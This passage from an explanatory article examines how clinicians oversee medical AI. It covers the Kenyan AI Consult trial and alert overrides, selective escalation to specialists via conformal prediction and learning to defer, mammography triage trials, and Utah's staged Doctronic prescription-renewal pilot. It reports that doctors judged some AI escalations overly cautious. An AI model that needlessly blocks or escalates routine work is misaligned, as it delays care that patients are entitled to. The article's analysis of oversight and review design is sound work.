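| Both clinics | 34 in 1,400 (2.4%) | 31 in 1,400 (2.2%) |

Treatment fails more often at clinic A, perhaps because its patients are sicker, and most of the patients in the AI group went there. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Adjustment corrects for it by comparing patients within each clinic.

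The two groups in the Kenyan trial had different mixes of clinics because the researchers randomly assigned clinical officers instead of individual patients. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients with AI Consult and 401 without it, while Pipeline had 90 with it and 585 without. If treatment failed more often at clinics like Zimmerman, the raw comparison made AI Consult look worse than it was. Differences between individual clinical officers could have had a similar effect.

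The adjusted ratio is therefore the better estimate, but it depends on a statistical model and remains uncertain. The estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That decrease appears only after adjustment, since the AI Consult group had slightly more failures in total.

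### Good advice that clinicians rejected

In the experiments with planted errors, clinicians often accepted wrong advice. At Penda, they often rejected good advice. The trial's expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and what the clinicians did about them:

| The panel's view of the advice | Alerts | What the clinician did | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 | Followed it fully | 195 |
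| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 | Followed it partly | 573 |
| Neutral | 40 | Did not follow it | 232 |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | | |

The panel judged that the clinician's decision to follow the advice or not was unjustified in 716 cases (71.6%). Clinicians had fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, so they rejected some or all of it in at least 521 of the unjustified decisions. The panel had doubts about the advice in only 82 cases. In the panel's view, then, clinicians rejected some or all of a safe recommendation without good reason in at least 439 cases.

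Some of these rejections may have been more reasonable than they looked, because the clinician knew something that was not in the notes or the patient had refused a test. Some of the rejected advice may also have been safe but of little use. Njeri told NPR that she found the recommendations helpful about half the time, though they were seldom wrong.

The order of decisions may help explain why clinicians resisted good advice here but accepted bad advice elsewhere. A clinician who sees the AI's answer first can save effort by accepting it, but one who has already made a decision, and perhaps explained it to the patient, saves effort by ignoring the alert. Bad experiences may also have reduced trust. Clinicians told Obong'o and colleagues that the first version sometimes recommended medicines not available in Kenya, and once misidentified a cough syrup as an antibiotic.

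A review of that first version suggests that clinicians can reject good advice and accept bad advice from the same tool. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians examined 1,469 visits in which clinicians had asked for advice. The clinicians changed nothing in 62% of them. The tool gave harmful advice in 115 visits, and the final notes at least partly reflected it in 67 of those (58%). Advice reduced the risk to the patient in only 22% of the visits where the clinician's first notes had raised a safety concern.

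This comparison probably exaggerates how readily clinicians followed bad advice. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found that most involved an omission by the AI, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. A clinician could "follow" that advice by changing nothing, although the AI had still failed as a check.

An alert also has to reach the clinician. Korom and colleagues describe an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen who died after AI Consult produced several red alerts, including advice to give oxygen. This was early in the rollout, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw these alerts.

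### Alert fatigue

Clinicians who see too many unhelpful warnings may start dismissing them unread, a problem called alert fatigue. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding warnings can become a habit, so that clinicians also miss the occasional one that could prevent harm. Most of the evidence comes from older software that applies fixed rules, such as drug interaction checkers, but an LLM that raises too many alerts could cause the same problem.

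Override rates for such warnings can be very high. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports that providers overrode 98% of the 850,672 medication alerts they saw in 2023. Pharmacists saw the most alerts, followed by medical residents.

Grading alerts by severity, as Penda does, can reserve interruptions for the most serious problems. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a specialist hospital with three levels of alert. The system intercepted the prescription after 96.9% of mandatory alerts, 54.2% of warnings and 1.0% of reminders. More than 51,000 reminders appeared without stopping a prescription. Mandatory alerts changed what doctors prescribed, but the interception rate doesn't measure whether those changes were right.

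Hospitals can also require a reason for overriding a serious alert, or use machine learning to hide alerts that a particular doctor tends to ignore. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that both were feasible in single-site studies. Hiding alerts this way seems risky, because a doctor who habitually ignores a good warning would stop seeing it.

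### What an override rate reveals

A high override rate shows that clinicians dismiss most of a tool's alerts, but not whether they dismiss the right ones. If software raises 1,000 alerts and 50 are correct, a clinician who accepts only those 50 has an override rate of 95%. A clinician who accepts 50 alerts at random has the same rate but will catch only two or three of the real problems. A low rate is just as ambiguous, since clinicians may be accepting wrong advice.

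Some overrides only postpone a decision. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 59.6% of alerts about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Their most common reason was that they would repeat the measurement, which is often sensible before changing a patient's medicines.

Override rates for the same type of alert can also vary widely between departments. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings about painkillers that some patients break down slowly because of their genes. Clinicians overrode 37% of these alerts overall, but the rate was 4% in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology. Rheumatologists may have had good reasons, such as a patient having already taken the drug safely, but that can't be determined from the rate alone.

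The override rate depends on how an override is defined. In the Kenyan trial's sample of red alerts, the rate was 23% when counting only clinicians who rejected the advice completely, and 80% when including those who followed it partly. The panel's review was more informative than either figure because the panel judged both the advice and the response. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* recommends that managers also look at response times, the reasons for overrides and what happened afterwards.

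An override rate becomes harder to interpret once managers reward clinicians for lowering it. Penda's coaching and rankings probably helped clinicians act on good advice, but they also gave them a reason to agree with the software when it was wrong or to reword their notes until the alert cleared. Clinicians who followed every red alert in the trial's sample would have acted on 42 that the panel considered unsafe or inappropriate.

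## Sending only uncertain or dangerous cases to a specialist

Both prior approval and second-opinion software like AI Consult involve a clinician in every case. Selective review saves specialists' time by sending them only cases that the AI is likely to get wrong or in which a mistake could do serious harm. The AI handles the rest alone, so for those patients it is a decision-making tool.

### How the software sorts cases

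Selective review usually works like this:

1. The software checks the case against a list of fixed exclusions, and escalates it if any of them applies.
2. The AI produces an answer, plus a score for its own uncertainty or the patient's risk.
3. A rule compares the score with a threshold.
4. Depending on the result, the AI's answer takes effect or the case joins a specialist's queue.

Fixed exclusions send certain cases to a specialist however confident the AI is. For example, a prescription tool might never renew opioids by itself, and a skin tool might escalate every lesion that bleeds. Such rules send specialists many straightforward cases, but they are easy to audit and still work when the AI's confidence score is wrong.

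The simplest scoring rule is a confidence threshold. The AI handles a case alone if it gives its answer a probability of at least, say, 95%. This works as intended only if the AI is well calibrated, meaning about 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right.

The hospital can fix either the threshold or the share of cases it escalates. With a fixed threshold, more cases go to specialists when patients become harder to diagnose, and the queue may grow faster than they can clear it. If the software always escalates the least certain 20%, the workload is predictable, but in a difficult week it will handle cases that it would normally have passed on.

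### When review is worth its cost

Confidence alone is a poor guide, because some errors do much more harm than others. A better rule is to escalate a case when the expected harm of the AI's answer exceeds the expected harm of the specialist's answer plus the cost of review:

*p*<sub>AI</sub> × *H*<sub>AI</sub> > *p*<sub>S</sub> × *H*<sub>S</sub> + *c*

Here *p* is the probability of a wrong answer in this case, *H* is the harm a wrong answer would do, and *c* is the burden of the review, including the delay to this patient and others in the queue.

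Suppose an AI calls a mole benign with a 1% chance of missing a melanoma, and a dermatologist would have a 0.4% chance of missing it. If a missed melanoma does 1,000 units of harm and the burden of a review counts as 2 units, the expected total is 10 for the AI and 6 for the dermatologist, so the case should go to the dermatologist. If the possible cancer grows slowly and would do only 100 units of harm when missed, the totals are 1 for the AI and 2.4 for the dermatologist, so the AI should handle it.

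This rule doesn't always send the hardest cases to a specialist. If the AI and the specialist would both be guessing, the review takes time without improving the decision, and the patient may need another test instead. Hospitals have to estimate all these quantities from past cases, and they often know least about the specialist's error rate on difficult cases.

### What happens to the number of errors

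In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, the AI gets 50 wrong. The software escalates the 200 cases the AI is least certain about, which include 35 of the 50 errors. Specialists get 16 (8%) of those 200 cases wrong, and the other 15 AI errors remain among the 800 cases that nobody reviews. Reviewing 200 cases therefore reduces the total from 50 errors to 31.

The benefit depends on how well the uncertainty score picks out the AI's errors:

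| AI errors among the 200 escalated cases | AI errors nobody reviews | Specialists' errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 15 | 16 | 31 |
| 25 | 25 | 16 | 41 |
| 16 | 34 | 16 | 50 |
| 10 | 40 | 16 | 56 |

In the last row, the score is useless because the 200 escalated cases contain a fifth of the AI's errors, the same share as 200 cases chosen at random. The hospital pays for 200 reviews and ends up with more errors than before. This error count is slightly too pessimistic, since randomly chosen cases would be easier and specialists would make fewer mistakes on them. If specialists were wrong in only 4% of these cases, the total would be 48 errors, which is still little improvement for 200 reviews.

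Escalating more cases doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose the AI makes eight errors in the next 200 cases, and specialists would also make eight. Reviewing those cases would double the specialists' work and leave the total number of errors at 31.

### Sets of answers with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction replaces the AI's single answer with a set of possible answers, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. For example, a hospital might want the set to contain the correct diagnosis for at least 90% of patients with a rash. It takes 999 past patients with known diagnoses, looks up the probability the AI gave to each patient's correct diagnosis, and ranks the patients from the highest probability to the lowest. If the 900th patient's correct diagnosis had a probability of 30%, the set for each new patient will contain every diagnosis to which the AI gives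 at least 30%.

If new patients resemble the old ones, each is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 possible places in the ranking. There is therefore a 90% chance that the correct diagnosis reaches the 30% cut-off. With *n* past cases and an accepted error rate of α, the cut-off comes from the patient in place (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and:

P(the set contains the correct answer) ≥ 1 − α

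The size of the set can then determine who handles the case. If the AI gives eczema 55%, psoriasis 35% and ringworm 10%, the set contains eczema and psoriasis, and the patient goes to a dermatologist. If it gives eczema 92%, the set contains only eczema and the software can proceed.

The guarantee covers all the sets together, so it can mislead a hospital that acts only on those with a single answer. Suppose an AI assesses whether each of 1,000 patients has a disease, and its sets leave out the correct answer for 100 of them, as a 90% guarantee allows. For 600 patients, the set contains both "yes" and "no", so it can't be wrong. All 100 errors are then among the 400 patients whose sets contain a single answer, and the AI is wrong about a quarter of the patients it handles alone.

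A high average can also hide failure in a small group, such as the few women in a screening programme who have cancer. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that the guarantee doesn't hold for each diagnosis separately, and *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns of the same problem in subgroups of patients. A hospital can calibrate separately on patients with cancer, but it may not have enough past cases of a rare cancer.

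### Learning when a human would do better

Confidence thresholds and conformal sets do not account for how well the specialist would do. Learning to defer does, by training a model to choose between the AI and a human. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the approach to Madras and colleagues, who proposed it in 2018 to improve joint accuracy and fairness, and to Mozannar and Sontag, who worked out in 2020 how to train the predictor and the deferral rule together.

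The best-known medical example is CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which Google DeepMind (2023) developed with Google Research. CoDoC learns from the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the correct answer in past cases. It finds the ranges of scores in which clinicians were more accurate than the AI, and sends new cases in those ranges to a clinician. It works with an existing AI tool and does not need the images. In a simulation using past UK mammograms, it would have produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading while missing no more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%.

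*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applies a similar idea to liver scarring. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most severe stage, and the AI was better at diagnosing early scarring. Letting each handle what it did best reduced the need for radiologist assessment by 73.7–92.0%.

### The Swedish MASAI trial

The largest clinical evidence on selective review comes from MASAI, a Swedish mammography trial. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In MASAI, the AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. At least one radiologist therefore read every mammogram, and the AI determined only whether a second one did too.

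In earlier analyses, AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. But finding a cancer at screening helps a woman only if it would otherwise have harmed her. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) therefore counted interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They tend to be more aggressive.

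| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The article *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026) nevertheless presents it as a reduction. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did. That is good evidence that, for most women, one radiologist using this AI can safely read the mammograms instead of two radiologists.

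Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI support, yet only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared. Without AI, many of the extra cancers might therefore have stayed hidden until the next screening round. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them was overdiagnosis. In the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel considers a benefit more likely because most of the extra tumours were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. However, a small tumour may be a dangerous one caught early or one that would have stayed small. Later screening rounds should help settle this, because fewer cancers should turn up in the AI group next time if the AI caught them early.

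MASAI tested the triage and the marks on the images together, so it can't show how each would perform alone. It also used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI.

### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

Researchers have long considered letting AI clear some mammograms alone. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a 2020 Swedish study that sorted past mammograms into streams, including one with no radiologist, and found that AI could halve the human workload. Elías-Cabot and colleagues have since tested the idea in AITIC, a prospective trial in Córdoba, Spain. Two radiologists read 31,301 women's mammograms in the usual way. In parallel, AI scored the same mammograms from 1 to 10, labelled those scoring 1 to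 7 as normal, and sent the rest to two radiologists, who read them with the AI's help. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the detailed results.

| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms with no human reading | 0 | 19,917 |
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 4.8% | 5.5% |

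The AI strategy found 30 more cancers with 63.6% fewer readings. It also recalled about 220 more women and failed the trial's test for keeping recalls close to the usual rate.

These totals make automatic clearing look better than it was. The extra cancers were among the mammograms that radiologists read with AI support, and a hospital could use that support without leaving any mammogram unread. Clearing mammograms automatically saved 39,834 readings and missed 11 cancers that standard reading found, or about one missed cancer for every 3,600 readings saved. The missed cancers are a real drawback, but many screening programmes might accept them, especially if radiologists used the time to find other cancers.

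Nine of the 11 missed cancers were in women who had tomosynthesis, which takes X-rays from several angles to build a layered image, although fewer than half of the women had this type of scan. The true number of missed cancers may also be higher than 11, because some cancers would have been missed by both strategies. Every woman received both strategies, so the trial could not assess interval cancers, and no woman relied on the AI alone.

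*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a similar trade-off in a retrospective Norwegian study of 30,724 tomosynthesis scans. Using AI to sort the scans could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. In Córdoba, the cleared group contained 5.6% of the cancers found by standard reading.

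In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as the first such certification in the world for breast screening. At least one radiologist must read all remaining mammograms. MedTech Dive reports that the feature is available to screening programmes across Europe, subject to national guidelines, but Vara does not expect programmes to adopt it immediately.

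The best-known study of Vara's software covered more than 460,000 women in Germany, but radiologists stayed involved in the AI-supported reading, so it is weak evidence about clearing mammograms without a radiologist reading them. Health Imaging's *AI/radiologist combo improves breast cancer detection, decreases workloads* describes a more relevant test, in which a system referred mammograms to a radiologist when it was not certain enough to rule out cancer. That test used 1,193,197 past mammography studies, so it could not show how radiologists would behave when shown only the referred ones.

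Vara's certification covers only organised screening and excludes women who already have symptoms. The Córdoba figures suggest that where cancer is more common, more of the women the AI clears would have it. About one in 1,800 women whom the AI cleared had a cancer that standard reading found. If 6% of all the women examined had had cancer, as might happen in a clinic for breast lumps, and the AI had been as accurate as before, the figure would have been about one in 230.

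CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the £10 million trial should involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

### Confident errors and missing information

Selective review can't correct errors the AI is confident about. In the example with 1,000 cases, 15 errors remain because the uncertainty score didn't flag them, and better specialists would not reduce that number. Checking a random sample of cleared cases helps estimate how many such errors there are, but a 10% sample in Córdoba would have contained only about one of the 11 missed cancers.

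Another approach is to escalate cases in which the AI and a human reader disagree. Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* describes an NHS study of mammograms from 125,000 women in which Google's AI replaced one of the two human readers and a third expert settled disagreements. Escalating disagreements can catch an error that the AI makes with complete confidence, provided the human reader gets the case right. The AI found more cancers and recalled fewer women than human readers did, but the third expert was needed more often than with two human readers, which used up some of the time saved.

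Missing information can make an AI more confident than it should be. If a patient's record doesn't mention weight loss, she may not have lost weight, or nobody may have asked. Software that treats the gap as a "no" may clear her with a high confidence score. It is safer to check for essential information before the AI scores the case, and to escalate the case if any is missing. Penda's software similarly raises a red alert when vital signs are missing.

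### When the patients change

An uncertainty score that works well in one hospital can fail badly in another. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models that predict chronic kidney disease. Conformal prediction gave each patient a set of possible answers, which was meant to include the right one for 90% of patients. It did so for 97% at first, but for only 22–25% in a different collection of hospital records. Two of the models still gave a single answer for at least 99% of the new patients, and about three quarters of those answers were wrong. A rule that escalated only patients with more than one possible answer would have sent almost none of them to a specialist.

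The researchers point out that such a fall is a clear warning that the model no longer suits its patients. However, a hospital can measure the fall only once it knows the correct diagnoses, and by then the AI may have cleared many people.

The effect of a change in the data is also hard to predict. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) used the COVID-19 pandemic to study several prediction tasks. Before the pandemic, the prediction sets contained the right answer 84–100% of the time, but afterwards they did so 12–100% of the time, depending on the task. Standard statistical tests detected the change in every task but could not distinguish harmless changes from disastrous ones. A method that adjusts the sets as new results arrive restored the average success rate but made the sets much less informative, which in a clinic would mean escalating many more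 patients.

Even a change in how common each disease is can break the guarantee. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* recommends adjusting the calibration cases to match the expected mix of diseases, or collecting new ones at each site.

### Specialists who see only the hard cases

The share of reading time saved is usually smaller than the share of cases removed, because the remaining cases take longer to read. Suppose a radiologist spends 30 seconds on a mammogram that the AI would clear and 90 seconds on any other. The Córdoba strategy would then have cut reading time by about 37%, although it cut the number of readings by 63.6%. A hospital that reduced its staff in proportion to the number of readings would leave the remaining radiologists too little time for the most difficult cases.

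Specialists may also judge cases differently when they no longer see the easy ones. In Córdoba, at least one of the strategies found cancer in about eight of every 1,000 women, compared with 21 of every 1,000 whose mammograms the AI passed to radiologists. Radiologists who expect more cancer may recall more women, although the AI's marks could also explain the rise in recalls. Trainees who rarely see normal scans may find it harder to learn how much normal scans vary.

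These changes are a particular problem for learning to defer, which relies on records of specialists' past accuracy. If the specialists become tired or less practised, the software will keep sending them cases it should handle differently. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) acknowledges that its analysis does not cover changes in experts' behaviour or limits on their availability. It also warns of over-reliance on imperfect experts and of error rates that differ between groups of patients.

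Updating the software requires new cases that specialists have judged for themselves. Once the AI clears most patients alone, the hospital stops collecting those judgements for the cleared cases. It can still collect some by sending specialists a random sample of cleared cases, mixed in with the escalated ones and without the AI's answer. This also gives specialists some easy cases to read, but it takes up some of the time that selective review was meant to save.

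## Removing human review in stages, as Utah has tried with prescription renewals

Before letting an AI act alone, a hospital or regulator can have clinicians check all of its work and count how often they find errors. Staged release, also called staged autonomy, builds on this by having clinicians first approve each of the AI's decisions before it takes effect, then review every case afterward, and finally review only a sample.

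Each reduction in human review needs its own test. Before prior approval ends, the people running the programme should know how often reviewers stopped a harmful output, because such outputs will then reach patients. Before clinicians switch to reviewing samples, they should confirm that the AI is still performing well and that reviewers have been finding its errors in time to act on them. The programme also needs a rule for returning to the previous stage, for instance after a serious error or a change to the model.

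Repeat prescriptions suit this approach better than many other decisions. If an AI wrongly renews a prescription for blood pressure tablets and a doctor notices the next day, the patient has probably taken only one or two more tablets, and the doctor can phone to stop the rest. Next-day review is much less useful when a single dose can do serious harm.

### What Doctronic may renew

In January 2026 Utah let the telehealth company Doctronic begin renewing prescriptions with AI. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although it is titled a draft, the state and the company signed it in October 2025. The agreement runs for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more, and either side can end it at any time.

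The agreement lists 192 medicines, from vitamin E and melatonin to antidepressants, contraceptives, diabetes tablets and blood thinners. The AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. The list leaves out injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to a memorandum of 6 May from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026). After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

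The patient first proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software checks this information against records from Surescripts, a national prescription network. It then asks whether the drug is working, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests that were due. If the AI approves the renewal, the pharmacist receives it labeled as coming from an AI. Medical Economics (2026) reports that each renewal costs $4 and that patients the AI does not clear are offered a free video visit with a physician.

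A case goes to one of Doctronic's doctors in any of these situations:

- Surescripts has a more recent prescription, for example with a different dose.
- The patient's information conflicts, the case is too complex or falls outside the guidelines, or the drug may be causing complications.
- The pharmacist has a concern.
- The patient asks for a human, which she can do at any point.

The agreement does not say how complex a case must be before the AI escalates it.

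### The three phases

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

Published accounts of these numbers conflict. Medical Economics reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (November 2026) gave a similar description. The signed agreement uses a count of patients across all drugs, as does *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary by Michelle Mello, who studies health policy and law at Stanford. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase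 two as a review of a 10% sample, but the agreement requires doctors to review every case in that phase.

Counting by drug class would be much stricter. The list has nine classes, so doctors would have to approve 2,250 renewals before the AI could act alone in all of them. Under the agreement, the AI could leave phase one after handling very few patients on blood thinners.

The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no figure the company must reach. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), Doctronic must show consistent safety before it can move to phase two. The state therefore has to decide what is safe enough after seeing the results, when it may be tempted to accept whatever rate the AI achieved.

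### What the state agreed not to enforce

Utah normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. Its licensing division has promised not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice, as long as the company keeps to the agreement and the AI only renews prescriptions. The division also won't discipline clinicians merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, provided they have no direct contact with the patient. In phases two and three, a prescription could therefore go out under the name of a clinician who hadn't read it.

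The agreement also relaxes some duties of telehealth providers, including keeping a medical record and making it available to the patient. It does not waive federal law, privacy law or a patient's right to sue. Doctronic must send the state monthly figures on approvals, denials and doctors' agreement with the AI, and report any complaints or harm it learns about.

### How much a clean record proves

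Suppose doctors review 250 of the AI's decisions and find no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, because an AI that makes occasional mistakes can get 250 cases right in a row by luck. If the error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* correct decisions in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

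Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation is poor for very small numbers, so the first row of this table uses the exact formula.

| Cases reviewed, with no errors | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

At 100 renewals a day, an error rate of 1.2% means more than one wrong renewal every day, while 0.3% means about two a week. Whether either rate is acceptable depends on the drug, since two unnecessary vitamin prescriptions a week hardly matter but two wrong renewals of a blood thinner could kill someone. If only ten of the first 250 patients took blood thinners, the error rate for that group could plausibly be as high as 26% even if all ten renewals were correct.

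The rule also works only if reviewers notice every error. If they catch 60% of errors, finding none in 250 cases is compatible with a true error rate as high as 2%. Even if they miss nothing, finding one error in the 250 cases raises the upper limit from 1.2% to about 1.9%.

### What the reviewing doctors found

In May the state published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Different reports say that doctors agreed with 91% or 97% of the recommended renewals. Fierce Healthcare explains that 91% is the share the first doctor approved. When that doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, a second doctor looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate. For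 every 1,000 requests, that works out roughly as follows:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, and only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, and neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| AI escalated, and the doctor thought this was right | 193 |
| AI escalated, and the doctor thought this was too cautious | 87 |

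The 97% agreement rate is biased upward because a second doctor reviewed only the cases that the first had doubted, so the second review could only raise it. A second doctor would probably have questioned some of the 655 renewals that the first approved, had they been reviewed again.

Doctors also disagree with one another about ordinary prescriptions, so 91% agreement does not mean the AI was wrong in 9% of cases. *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah slide presentation for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is encouraging, but the reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered. In a stronger test, outside reviewers would judge a mix of the AI's renewals and ones doctors had handled in the usual way, without knowing which were which.

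Later figures come from the Utah Investigative Journalism Project, which obtained Doctronic's reports to the state. The broadcaster KUER published the figures in October. According to Nonalgorithmic, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. The rest may include requests that patients abandoned, requests for drugs that were not on the list and requests that went to a doctor. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and there were safety concerns.

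If those 13 were among the fewer than 600 completed renewals, they made up more than 2% of the total. At that rate, an AI would almost certainly produce at least one in 250 renewals. In phase one, a doctor can stop such a renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. With a 10% sample, doctors would have seen only one or two of the 13, after the prescriptions had gone out.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status report after about three months, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, mentions no serious safety incidents and describes the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, but the office judged that the system's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. Because a doctor approved every renewal, the absence of reported incidents is evidence about the AI and the doctor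 together and can't show what would have happened without the doctor.

Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that in July Doctronic had expected to fully automate renewals soon. The 2,317 requests very probably came from more than 250 patients, so the state seems to be treating 250 as a minimum.

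### When the company changes the system

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors had found 31% of escalations too cautious. This could spare patients a delay. But a looser rule might also approve some of the cases that doctors thought the AI was right to escalate, and no one could tell how many from the old version's results.

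The evidence from a staged release applies to the version that clinicians reviewed. TechTarget reports that Mello warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to a tool after its adoption and those changes get less scrutiny than the original tool did. A sensible rule would return the affected drugs to prior approval after any change to the model, its questions or its escalation threshold. For a small change, the company could first run the old and new versions on past requests and have doctors review only the cases where the results differ.

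### The medical board's request to suspend the pilot

On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter with the names of 11 members. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment, because a patient may need a different dose, have developed side effects or have started another drug that interacts with the first. Without that assessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

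The Department of Commerce refused the next day. It pointed out that a doctor was approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before the launch, and that the board's role was advisory. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the department called the board's concerns "rooted in misperceptions" and said the law did not require it to consult the board.

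The department was right about phase one, but its main reason for refusing will no longer apply once the AI can send prescriptions by itself. The American College of Physicians (ACP) acknowledged that doctors were reviewing renewals in the current phase, and objected to letting an AI approve them independently. Its letter described a refill request as a chance to notice that a patient's condition is getting worse.

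The board's argument also has a weakness, because many renewals in ordinary practice don't involve the careful assessment the board describes. According to the state's May memorandum, a covering clinician often works through a queue of requests with little individual review. A patient who runs out of tablets while waiting for an appointment can also be harmed. The memorandum cites an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed, although many of them have reasons that a faster renewal would not fix. After three months, Utah had no good evidence on the pilot's benefits because it had left most of those measurements until later phases.

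Relations have since improved. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI policy office, told Fierce Healthcare that the office and the board had set up a joint working group.

### Blood tests the AI cannot see

An AI can escalate a case only if something in its information suggests a problem. Surescripts records can show that a patient collected her metformin, a diabetes drug, but not that her kidneys have been failing since her last prescription. If she feels well and answers every question honestly, nothing triggers an escalation.

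Researchers argued in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," according to Nonalgorithmic. They found no public evidence that the AI had access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. The AI asks whether patients have had the tests they need, and TechTarget reports that it escalated some cases because new laboratory work was necessary. These questions help identify missing tests, but not a worrying result that the patient has forgotten or never heard about.

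In its May memorandum, the state considered three ways to deal with the problem:

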